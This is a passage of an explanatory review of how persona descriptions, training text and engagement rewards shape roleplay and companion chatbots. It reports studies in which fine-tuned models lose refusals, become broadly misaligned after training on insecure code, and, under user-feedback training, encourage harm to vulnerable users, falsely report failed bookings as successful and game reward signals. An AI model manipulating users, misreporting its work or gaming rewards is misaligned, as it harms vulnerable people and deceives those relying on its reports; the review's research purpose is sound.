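A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual assistant manner. It stated that the model was an AI without personal preferences and gave an example of a short, correctly formatted answer. But other short interventions sometimes worked just as well, so the benefit may come from interrupting the conversation with a clear instruction rather than from reminding the model of its identity. The size of the original drift is also uncertain, because judges from different companies disagreed, on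 average across all sessions, about whether the models had drifted at all.

These results are compatible with the finding that models stay near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis in coding conversations. Ding and colleagues measured answers to unrelated questions after long sessions, while Lu and colleagues measured activations during much shorter ones. A model might behave like an ordinary assistant while fixing a program but answer a personal question less cautiously afterwards.

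### When the description goes missing

A character can also change because the software stops sending its description. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic status checks, Paul answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and claiming it couldn't message the user on Discord, where they were already talking.

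At first, Fraile Navarro suspected that the repeated checks had gradually weakened the persona. He tested this 46 times with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, and the persona never failed. He then found that the software had sent the persona only when the session began. Whenever the session resumed, the model received the conversation history and the software's basic system prompt, but not the description of Paul.

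In a controlled test, the agent had no failures in 20 sessions when the software sent the persona on every turn. When the software sent it only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as another person or not recognising that a user was speaking to it. One status check was enough for failures to occur, and more checks made little difference to how often they did. Putting the persona back in the system prompt fixed the problem in every session where this was tested.

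The conversation history alone could sometimes maintain the persona. When the agent, speaking as Paul, had just had a detailed conversation with a person, it didn't treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions, even without the description. An automatic check gave the agent much less to imitate. Something similar may happen on a companion app if a user returns after a break with a one-word greeting, but Fraile Navarro tested only one model and one kind of software, and no companion products.

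A user might not notice that the agent had lost its persona. In another test, the user didn't address the agent as Paul, and it chatted normally in all ten sessions. But when Fraile Navarro asked who he was talking to, it identified itself as Claude every time. Telling the agent that the conversation was on Discord restored normal behaviour in only 13 of 37 failed sessions, and even then it usually didn't identify itself as Paul.

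Restoring a missing description had a larger and more reliable effect than any of the reminders given to the simulated students. But the reminders addressed a harder problem, because those models already had their descriptions and drifted anyway. Fraile Navarro mainly checked whether the agent still spoke as Paul, while Leins and colleagues measured how strongly the students showed particular traits. Sending the description on every turn may keep Matthias answering to his name, but he could still lose his bad temper.

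## What does the training text teach a roleplay model to do?

Even when an app sends Matthias's description on every turn, that description may be only a few lines long. The model fills in the rest, including how a bad-tempered innkeeper talks, with patterns from its training text.

A roleplay model usually learns from text in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge mixed collection of web pages, books and other writing. In fine-tuning, a form of post-training, a developer trains it further on a much smaller set of text chosen for roleplay, such as adventure stories or conversations in character. AI Dungeon is a useful example of what fine-tuning can add, because the text used to fine-tune an early version became public.

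### The stories behind AI Dungeon

Nick Walton built the first AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019, using a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, a history of the game, Walton fine-tuned the full model on branching stories from ChooseYourStory.com, a site for amateur writers. *Here Be Dragons* puts the stories at 30 megabytes of text. OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2 on more than 40 gigabytes, so the stories added less than 0.1% to the model's training text.

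Such a small addition can still change a model noticeably, because it comes last and is repeated during training. Walton settled on a version trained on the stories about twice. When he used smaller batches, the model became biased towards the parts it had been trained on most recently.

He picked stories written in the second person and turned them into long adventures in which narration alternates with the reader's choices. The model learned from these adventures to respond to each action by describing what happens to "you".

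It also learned names from the training text, and players kept meeting svelks (a kind of dark elf), a man called Kyros and a Count Grey in unrelated adventures. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, records that this became a running joke, which Latitude eventually acknowledged. Some ChooseYourStory writers had already been upset to find their stories in a public code repository, and 50 Years of Text Games reports that they later saw their characters' names in the game suspiciously often.

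An invented name can help identify the text a model learned it from. If a character named Count Grey appears in a player's story about a space station, chance may explain why he appeared in that scene, but the model almost certainly learned his name from the fine-tuning text.

### Where the violence came from

Violent output is much harder to trace to the training text. In 2021, Aurora, a pseudonymous critic of Latitude who was angry about the company's new content filter, searched a recovered copy of the training file. In *AuroraPurgatio*, Aurora found that the file came from 93 hand-picked stories and contained abduction, torture, murder, sexual assault and discrimination. Several characters whom players kept meeting do terrible things in the original stories. Walton had confirmed in December 2019 that this file was the training data.

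Aurora concludes that Latitude's own fine-tuning was the main source of the content for which it was punishing players. The file does show that the company trained its model on very dark fiction. Aurora's conclusion is less secure, because the quoted passages were chosen to shock and don't show how much of the file is like them. GPT-2 had also been trained on plenty of violent web text. The hackathon version, which came before the ChooseYourStory training, was already producing corpses, ghouls and battles, although its opening text encouraged such content by mentioning a murdered family and legions of the undead.

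The recent story also affects what the model writes. In one game from the launch, a player typed "Kill dragon" and the narrator had the hero swing his sword. The player then typed "kiss dragon", and the hero plunged the sword into its chest. The model may have learned from adventure stories that people fight dragons, but the hero was also already swinging his sword when the player typed the second command. A researcher could separate these causes by giving the same openings to GPT-2 with and without the fine-tuning and counting the violent continuations.

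Latitude probably reused the stories from GPT-2's fine-tuning when it moved AI Dungeon to GPT-3. Mind Matters (2020) quotes Walton's announcement of the move, which mentions "fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data". In August 2020, people were using the game to judge what GPT-3 could do, and Walton, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), told them it was a poor test. Latitude had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, disabled certain tokens, and limited its input to about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. When a player wrote a custom opening, GPT-2 still produced the first continuation. A disturbing AI Dungeon story from that summer is therefore weak evidence about GPT-3 itself.

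In the posts, Walton doesn't say which text adventures Latitude used. Aurora reports that the old characters still turned up in the GPT-3 versions in May 2021, usually in the same sort of role as in the file. Aurora tested this by typing the characters' names into the game, which would prompt any model to write about them. But a model not trained on the stories could only have guessed what a svelk was, so the result suggests at least some of the original text was still in use.

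Latitude's newer models also have habits from training. AI Dungeon's help pages advise players to avoid the words "protagonist" and "main character" in their notes, because these can trigger a model's second-person training. They also say that the model Wayfarer Small was not trained to act on the player's behalf. Players who try to make it do so will find it very hard, and the story is likely to slow down and repeat itself. A model may not follow a written instruction if training has made the requested behavior unlikely.

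### Fan fiction, chat logs and invented dialogue

A model can learn to write fan fiction without special training. AI Weirdness' *Dungeon crawling or lucid dreaming* (2019) describes getting fan fiction from the basic GPT-2, which had learned it from web text. The *‘GPT-2 fiction’ directory*, part of an online archive, lists a collection of Archive of Our Own stories dated December 2019 and a GPT-2 model from January 2020 named after the same site. The Character.AI user who blamed fan fiction for a character's disregard of consent therefore had a plausible theory, though these files can't confirm it for Character.AI's models.

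Developers have also used logs of roleplay chats. PIPPA, a dataset released in 2023, contains more than a million messages from about 26,000 conversations, which Character.AI users donated. Real users write odd, abrupt and repetitive things that a novelist would leave out, so the logs are closer to what a companion app receives. But Character.AI's model wrote the characters' side, and a model trained on these logs will copy its tendencies, including any hasty proposals. The donors were enthusiasts, whose tastes may differ from those of other users. If a log keeps only the version of each reply that the user accepted, a model trained on it also learns from the user's choices.

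Scripts contain dialogue that a person wrote for a particular character. ChatHaruhi, another 2023 project, took lines from films, television and novels and added conversations written by language models. A script is a good record of how a villain talks at dramatic moments, but it has few examples of him in ordinary situations, such as ordering lunch. A model trained on it may therefore sound too dramatic in casual conversation.

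Synthetic conversations can fill that gap. RoleBench has about 168,000 samples covering 95 English-language and five Chinese-language characters. Language models generated the answers in each character's voice, using a profile written for the dataset and ordinary instructions taken from other datasets. This is an inexpensive way to cover everyday subjects, but the new model learns another model's portrayal of the character. If that portrayal is a caricature, training will reinforce it.

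In 2024, Character.AI planned to build on other companies' models more often. The company that makes such a model chooses its pretraining text, and Character.AI's own data can only adjust what the model has already learned. The same applies to any small developer who starts from an open-weight model.

### One model for each of 95 characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how training a model on a character changes its refusals. They started with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained 95 copies of it, each on one English-language character from RoleBench, so that the character did not depend on a description in the prompt.

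The researchers scored roleplay by how closely the wording of the model's answers matched that of reference answers. The score, out of 100, averages two tests, one with general instructions and one with questions about the character's life and knowledge. Training raised it from 19.62 to 27.32. Putting the character's profile in the untrained model's system prompt raised it to 21.49, about a quarter of the gain from training.

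The safety test used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 98.46% for the original model to 74.78% for the average character, so the number of requests not refused rose from about eight to about 131.

The size of the fall depended on the character. The refusal rate for harmful requests was only 23.5% for Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, and 44.7% for Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*. It was 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for a character called Queen Catherine. In the paper's opening example, though, a model uses the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify something harmful.

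Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with roleplay. But that can't easily explain why Krueger lost so much more than Queen Catherine under the same training method. The content of the examples probably matters too, and abrasive characters seem to teach the model to be less careful with requests unrelated to their stories.

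However, the researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that it explicitly rejected the request. If Krueger laughs at the user, makes a threat and gives no useful information, the test may still count his answer as a failure. Villains are more likely than physicists to answer this way, so some of the gap between them may come from their manner of speaking. Separately judging whether each answer was useful for causing harm would show how much.

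### A remedy that scores each example

Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep more of the model's refusals while it learned the character. Their method, SaRFT, first looks for risky examples in the training data by comparing three versions of the same model that differ only in their system prompts. The reference version has no system prompt, the role version has the character's profile, and the unsafe version has the profile plus instructions to behave badly.

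Each training example consists of a prompt x and a reply y. If π(y | x) is the probability that a version gives to that reply, the two scores are

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The first score, s_role, is high if playing the character makes the reply more likely, and the second, s_unsafe, is high if playing a badly behaved version of the character does. The method marks an example as "harmful" when s_role < s_unsafe. Both scores divide by the same reference probability, so it cancels out, and an example is marked harmful when the unsafe version is more likely than the role version to write the reply.

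Suppose one of Matthias's training replies insults a guest. If his profile makes the insult twice as likely as in the reference version, s_role is log 2, or about 0.69. If the unsafe version makes it three times as likely, s_unsafe is log 3, or about 1.10, and the method marks the insult. If his profile alone made it four times as likely, the method would class it as ordinary bad temper and leave it unmarked.

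The second step trains the model on all the examples, including the marked ones, but with an extra penalty. The total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = L_CE + λ · L_KL

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the character's replies. L_KL is a penalty, applied only to the marked examples, that measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets its strength. The model therefore still learns from Matthias's insult, but the penalty pulls it back towards the original model's probabilities.

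The researchers tested the remedy on ten of the characters, of which they considered four positive, four negative and two hard to classify. The table averages the results over these ten characters. Its refusal rates are also averaged over three sets of harmful requests, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for AdvBench alone.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
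|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Role score | 21.50 | 26.62 | 26.91 |
| | Refusal rate | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Role score | 18.84 | 26.44 | 26.33 |
| | Refusal rate | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Role score | 19.91 | 28.58 | 28.69 |
| | Refusal rate | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

The remedy recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals with almost no change in the role score. Without the remedy, ordinary fine-tuning lowered LLaMA's refusal rate by 22 percentage points and Gemma's by less than seven, so the same roleplay data can affect models quite differently.

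How the method selects examples seems to matter less than the penalty. Applying the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples led LLaMA to refuse 82.86% of requests, about 70% of the full method's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Using the two scores to choose the examples raised the refusal rate by a further four points and slightly improved the role score. A developer who skipped the scoring step might still get much of the benefit by keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data.

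Another method, which changes how the trained model picks its words without changing its training, brought LLaMA's refusals back to 94.48%. This was the strongest protection in the comparison, but it made the characters noticeably weaker. LLaMA's role score fell to 23.67, less than halfway from the original model's score to the fine-tuned model's. The study tested only small models, with nine billion parameters or fewer, and no users talked to them.

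### Refusing a request and escalating a story

Krueger's test, like the one given to Lestat, consists of separate requests, so his 23.5% does not measure how often his stories turn violent. A story can turn violent without the user making any request that Matthias could refuse, for example if he shouts, then throws a mug, then bars the door.

A model trained on a villain's lines might answer a dangerous question when asked directly but play a quiet evening at an inn without any harmful output. A reply that fails the test may also be what a user roleplaying a horror story wants, as long as the danger stays in the fiction.

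The role score is similarly weak because it measures how much a reply's wording overlaps with a reference answer. That overlap only roughly indicates whether someone would find the character convincing, and it doesn't measure how the story develops. To test whether these results relate to escalation, a researcher could start all 95 models in the same calm scene with the same simulated guest and score the intensity of every reply over thirty or forty turns. If the villain models' scenes escalated faster even when the guest stayed polite, the training text would be a likely cause.

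### Predicting what a dataset will teach

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the model's activations to estimate what a dataset will do before a developer pays to train on it. The method resembles the Assistant Axis, but each vector stands for one trait, such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up.

To find the sycophancy vector, the researchers ask the model the same questions under system prompts that encourage flattery and under others that discourage it. The vector v is again the difference between two averages, one for the flattering answers and one for the others. Answers that lie further along v are usually more sycophantic.

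To screen a dataset, they take each prompt x and compare the reply in the data, y, with the reply the model would have written by itself, y′. If a(x, y) stands for the average activations for a reply and v has length 1, the score for the whole dataset is the average of

[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v

A large positive score predicts that training on the data will make the model more sycophantic. In tests on two small open-weight models, datasets with higher scores shifted the models further towards the trait.

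A training example changes a model more when it differs from the reply the model would have given anyway. A fawning answer to a compliment has little effect on a model that would already have fawned, but it shifts the behavior of one that would have given a polite thank-you. A dataset full of possessive lovers might therefore change one model a great deal and another hardly at all, which could be part of the reason LLaMA and Gemma reacted so differently to the RoleBench characters.

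The researchers also applied the method to a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some examples that scored highly for sycophancy were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay. This suggests that a developer who trains on such chats to make a better romantic partner may also get a model that agrees too readily in other conversations. But the screen only finds traits that someone has thought to look for, and the paper didn't test whether its scores predict escalation in a long story. A vector for jealousy or for raising the stakes of a scene would be natural to try.

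### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change a model's behavior well beyond the subject of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained no violence, politics or talk about AI. But the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

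In a control experiment, the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The assistant replied with the same code, but training on these conversations did not produce the broad change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would write each reply. Somebody who secretly hands over dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but writing the same code for a class is just being helpful.

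OpenAI researchers that year found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona" inside a model that had changed in this way. The pattern was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's usual behaviour.

These experiments help explain Krueger's results. A model trained on his lines may learn a general disposition along with the catchphrases, and then apply it to requests that have nothing to do with the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films. The control experiment suggests that a villain's lines may do less damage when the surrounding text makes clear that someone asked for a villain. This is inferred from experiments on computer code, not fiction. One could test it directly by training two models on the same cruel dialogue, one with a character description before each scene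 and one without.

Svelks are an example of a much narrower kind of leakage. A model can repeat Count Grey's name in the wrong story without having become crueller in general. Finding out whether AI Dungeon's model had also picked up a darker disposition from the 93 stories would require the comparison with an untrained GPT-2.

### What filtering removes

If Latitude had removed the darkest of the 93 stories from its training data, players would presumably have met fewer of the characters in them. But the company would also have had less text in the second-person style it needed, and a model trained only on gentle stories might write unconvincing fantasy battles.

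Zhao and colleagues looked at which RoleBench examples their method had marked as harmful. Holding the model back on these examples weakened some characters more than others. Stephen Hawking's marked replies had less of his manner than his unmarked ones, so he lost little. Gaston's marked replies, about 41% of his examples, were the more abrasive and exaggerated ones, and those traits are a large part of what makes him recognizable. His role score might not reflect the loss, because it measures overlap in wording and not whether he is still funny.

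The method also applies the label "harmful" too broadly. It marked almost 20% of Hawking's examples, and it seems unlikely that a fifth of his replies are dangerous. The rule only compares two versions of the model, so it will mark a bland reply if the unsafe version is slightly more likely to write it. A developer who deleted every marked example would lose a lot of ordinary conversation.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity produced less of it but were also worse at recognizing it. A roleplay model needs to recognize menace to write it well and to notice when a scene has become nastier than the player intended. Careful filtering by one developer also can't determine what every user gets, because modified models with their refusals removed are in circulation.

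Some methods limit what a model learns without deleting the text, such as the penalty in SaRFT. *Persona Vectors* describes another, which adds a trait's vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training has to change the model less to fit the data. The model ended up with less of the trait and kept most of its general ability.

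In roleplay data, what comes before the cruel lines may matter more than how many there are. If "Alice the Bully" insults the user after a description that calls her a bully, the model can learn to connect the insults with the description. If a kind innkeeper turns vicious for no visible reason, perhaps because his description or the earlier part of the conversation is missing from the log, the model may learn that innkeepers sometimes turn vicious without a reason.

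## What do the training objectives of companion and story models reward?

A model can learn from the same training text to write both a vicious innkeeper and a patient one. What the developer rewards partly determines which appears more often. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, whether the text is kind or cruel. A companion company may then train the model to please users or keep them talking, and most developers also train it to avoid harm.

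These aims can favour different replies to the same message. When the woman compliments Matthias's coat, a novelist may be most likely to have a man like him grunt. She may be most likely to reply if he proposes, perhaps to ask whether he is serious. A safety rater might prefer that he thank her. Companies usually combine the aims, so a character's behaviour also depends on how much weight each one gets.

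### LaMDA and the reward for being interesting

Google's dialogue model LaMDA is an early example of a system in which surprise counted in a reply's favor. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who both worked on it, later founded Character.AI. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had paid raters judge replies on three qualities. A sensible reply made sense in context and didn't contradict anything said earlier, and a specific reply suited the conversation at hand and wouldn't fit just any conversation. A reply could meet both standards and still be dull, so the team added interestingness. Raters marked a reply as interesting if it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it was unexpected, witty or insightful.

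LaMDA wrote several candidate replies and discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then chose the one with the highest value of

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose the three probabilities for Matthias's grunt are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, so it scores 3.25. If his proposal's probabilities are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, it scores 3.60 and wins, although it is less likely to make sense. But raters could call a reply interesting only if they had also called it sensible and specific, so a proposal with less than a 65% chance of seeming sensible couldn't outscore this grunt, however startling it was.

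Thoppilan and colleagues distinguished interestingness from the ability to draw the user into further conversation. Their formula shows that a leading developer was rewarding surprise by 2022, but it isn't evidence that Character.AI later used the same scoring.

### How Chai turned user behaviour into a reward

Chai's explicit goal was to retain users. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a system that the company built in several steps. Chai started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and used a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made the replies bland.

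They then labelled replies automatically by what users did next. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure. A stricter version required two more messages. They also tried labels based on whether the user regenerated the reply, and on the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of replies.

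These labels are crude. If the woman closes the app because her bus has arrived, Matthias's last reply counts as a failure, while the forty dull ones before it count as successes. Much of this noise should average out over Chai's 50 million examples. But each reply became one example, so heavy users have more influence. If a hundred people receive ten replies each and one person receives a thousand, that person supplies half the labels.

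Next, the researchers trained a reward model, usually a version of GPT-2, to predict the label from the end of the conversation and the new reply. In most later tests, its input was limited to the last 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), which in a long scene would probably leave out Matthias's description. The model could learn that proposals keep people talking, but it would have little information about whether a proposal suited him.

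For each user message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot model itself stayed the same.

### What choosing the best of four can change

This selection resembles a user regenerating a reply and keeping a favourite, except that the software does it before the user sees anything. The amount by which it can shift the output has a simple limit. Rank all possible replies by reward, so that u runs evenly from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Picking the best of N independent draws replaces the even density 1 with N·u^(N−1). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is then

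∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is exact if no two replies tie and an upper limit otherwise. For four candidates, it is 0.64 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

The effect on a particular reply depends on how the reward model ranks it. Matthias had a 3.5% chance of proposing at a temperature of 1. If the reward model scores the proposal highest, the woman sees it whenever at least one candidate contains it.

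| Candidates | Limit on the shift (nats) | Chance of a proposal if it ranks highest | Chance of a proposal if it ranks lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 13.3% | Under 0.001% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 24.8% | Under 0.001% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 43.4% | Under 0.001% |

When a reward model chooses from four candidates, it can make a reply at most four times as likely, but it can almost eliminate one that it scores badly. It can't produce a reply that the chatbot would never have written. If many characters on an app propose too soon, a reward model may have amplified a tendency the chatbot already had.

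### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its chatbot on live users with and without a reward model. To measure retention, the researchers put at least 10,000 new users in each group and checked how many were still using the app after 30 days. Irvine and colleagues report that with the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer and retention was more than 30% higher.

These two figures come from different tests. The paper's abstract attributes the higher retention to the longer conversations, but a comparison of three reward models shows a weaker connection.

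| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The one that predicted regenerations hardly changed conversation length but raised retention about twice as much. This may be because people talk longest to a character who leaves something unresolved, but come back to one whose replies they rarely have to regenerate. A regeneration is also a more direct sign than the end of a conversation that the user disliked a reply.

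The star ratings suggest that avoiding bad replies lengthens conversations more than finding excellent ones. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7%. Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to the writing. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

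### Chai's methods since 2023

According to a timeline on its website, Chai began training the chatbot itself with reinforcement learning in May 2023, to "decrease the probability a chat session ends", and doubled the number of candidate replies to eight that December. The company credits a method of training on users' preferences with a 20% rise in engagement in March 2024, and a newer method with a further 15% a year later. In November 2025, it said the goal of its research on larger models was "increasing user revenue and screentime". The following month it deployed two such models and reported a 25% rise in both revenue and screentime.

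Chai doesn't say how it measured these gains, so the timeline is better evidence of what the company was trying to increase than of how far it succeeded. Chai's *Applied Research* page also lists monetization and engagement as measures that improve when the AI does.

Chai also combines several language models, trained on different targets, at the level of a conversation. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), its paper on the method, measures engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. On its *AI Post Training* page, Chai claims a 30% improvement in retention. If different models write successive replies, Matthias could change his manner without any change in the conversation, and a user could not tell this from persona drift.

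*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) lists content safeguarding as one of the company's three principles, alongside system stability and transparency. The milestones in the timeline, however, concern engagement, retention, revenue and computing power.

### Hearts and needless goodbyes

Meta tried a different signal on its general assistant, Meta AI, where users reacted to about one message in a thousand with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight of the love reward, then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

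| Version | Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Safety violations in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The significance calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many. The 9.7% gain, which only just passed the usual threshold, is therefore less certain than it looks. The increases were largest in roleplay, relationship support and casual companionship, and the assistant's tone became more cheerful.

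The most strongly optimised version also began to end conversations unprompted. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell turn after turn. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one, so the model had learned to produce farewells. Both versions trained on love reactions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

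Chai's reward for another message would discourage this behaviour. Both companies treated their signal as a stand-in for satisfaction, but Chai's favours keeping the conversation open, while Meta's favours closing it warmly. Knowing that a company trains for engagement therefore isn't enough to predict how its characters will behave. Matthias might hint at a dark secret at the end of every message if he were trained on Chai's reward, or say goodnight before the woman had ordered supper if he were trained on Meta's.

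### Rewarding engagement and fidelity together

Meta was more cautious in training the model behind the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of this model. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies by how engaging they were. The team found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward. It used two behavioural signals, whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples.

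Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in what Meta calls breadth and 19.4% in what it calls depth. Over the project, the share of cases in which the model followed its instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and the share in which it violated them fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

More engaging characters can therefore also be more faithful, but Meta worked on fidelity separately. Annotators gently challenged each character, marked replies that broke its description, and rewrote a reply when both available versions failed. The reward model also received the character's instructions and the conversation history, so it could penalise a reply that was exciting but wrong for the character. A company that rewarded only continued conversation might not see the same improvement in fidelity.

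### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Training on user ratings can teach a model to give harmful replies if some users approve of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small Llama model, which already had safety training, on simulated users' positive and negative ratings of its replies. In one set of therapy-like conversations, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use.

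The researchers then had only 2% of users reward such replies. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users while responding appropriately to the rest. It could identify them from background text describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the result held when the text didn't call them gullible. The model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy. A companion character trained this way might behave well with nearly every tester but dangerously with a few vulnerable people.

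The remedies were unreliable. Adding examples from safety datasets improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking task, however, the model had first learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded, and after this screening was added it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

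The researchers designed the feedback themselves, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward these replies. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and training over longer ones was unstable. The love-reaction experiment is a partial check with real users, and its side effects were much milder. But Han and colleagues kept a separate safety reward throughout, and serious harm to 2% of users might not show up in their averages.

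### Why transcripts don't reveal the objective

Companies rarely publish their reward models, so outsiders have tried to infer the rewards from the models' behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. It used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the chatbots' responses. When users were distressed, Replika consistently asked questions and offered warmth, while GPT-4.1 tended to give advice. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its characters differ so much.

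Replika might ask these questions because it was trained to prolong conversations, or because its system prompt asks for a good listener. Chu and colleagues say that their method can't recover a company's training objective. They also removed roleplay unconnected with the user's real identity, so we can learn little from their results about a character like Matthias.

Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. This change doesn't imply that anyone had retrained it, because the researchers had given it a memory of earlier sessions and users' own behaviour may also have changed.

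### Villains who shout instead of scheming

Training a model to avoid harm may make it worse at playing harmful people. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked leading models to play 800 characters from fiction, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Other language models listed every departure from a character's personality and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The final score was

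S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total severity, Dₘ is the severity of the worst lapse, and T is the number of turns the character spoke. The average fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came when characters became selfish, before they became malicious.

In one scene, a manipulative queen, Maeve, confronts a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the study, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which the king shoved Maeve and threatened to send her back in pieces. If safety training caused this, it made the scene more openly violent than suited the characters. Yi and colleagues suggest that such training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression.

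That explanation is plausible but untested, because the main comparison is between different models, not the same model with and without safety training. It also only partly fits the ranking, since DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower on villains than the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training and whose poor results Yi and colleagues emphasise. Scheming may simply be harder to write, since the character has to pursue a plan while hiding it. The scoring formula could also contribute, because the gap between paragons and villains equals the bonus for about four extra turns of speech.

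Developers can push a model the other way, as when training on Freddy Krueger's lines weakened the model's refusals. In a more limited change, Latitude trained its Wayfarer story models for AI Dungeon so that players can fail. A narrator trained mainly to please might have a dragon miss every time, which would make the player's decisions meaningless. With a model that allows failure, a reckless attack can end badly, so the player can't be sure of the outcome. The hero can also fail in nonviolent ways, such as losing at cards, missing the last ferry or failing to persuade a guard.

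### Does rewarding engagement make stories more sexual or violent?

None of the results above directly answers this question. Irvine and colleagues report how long people talked, how often they regenerated replies, how they rated them and whether they returned, but not how sexual or violent the conversations were. Williams and colleagues found that rewarding approval increased encouragement of violence, but they used simulated users whose approval depended on that encouragement.

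The love-reaction experiment provides the closest evidence from real feedback. Safety violations were 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points higher in the two versions trained on love reactions. A reasonable explanation is that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, and the reward model sometimes scored justified refusals too low. But tripling the weight on love didn't increase violations further. The measure also covers harmful answers in general, not the intensity of a story.

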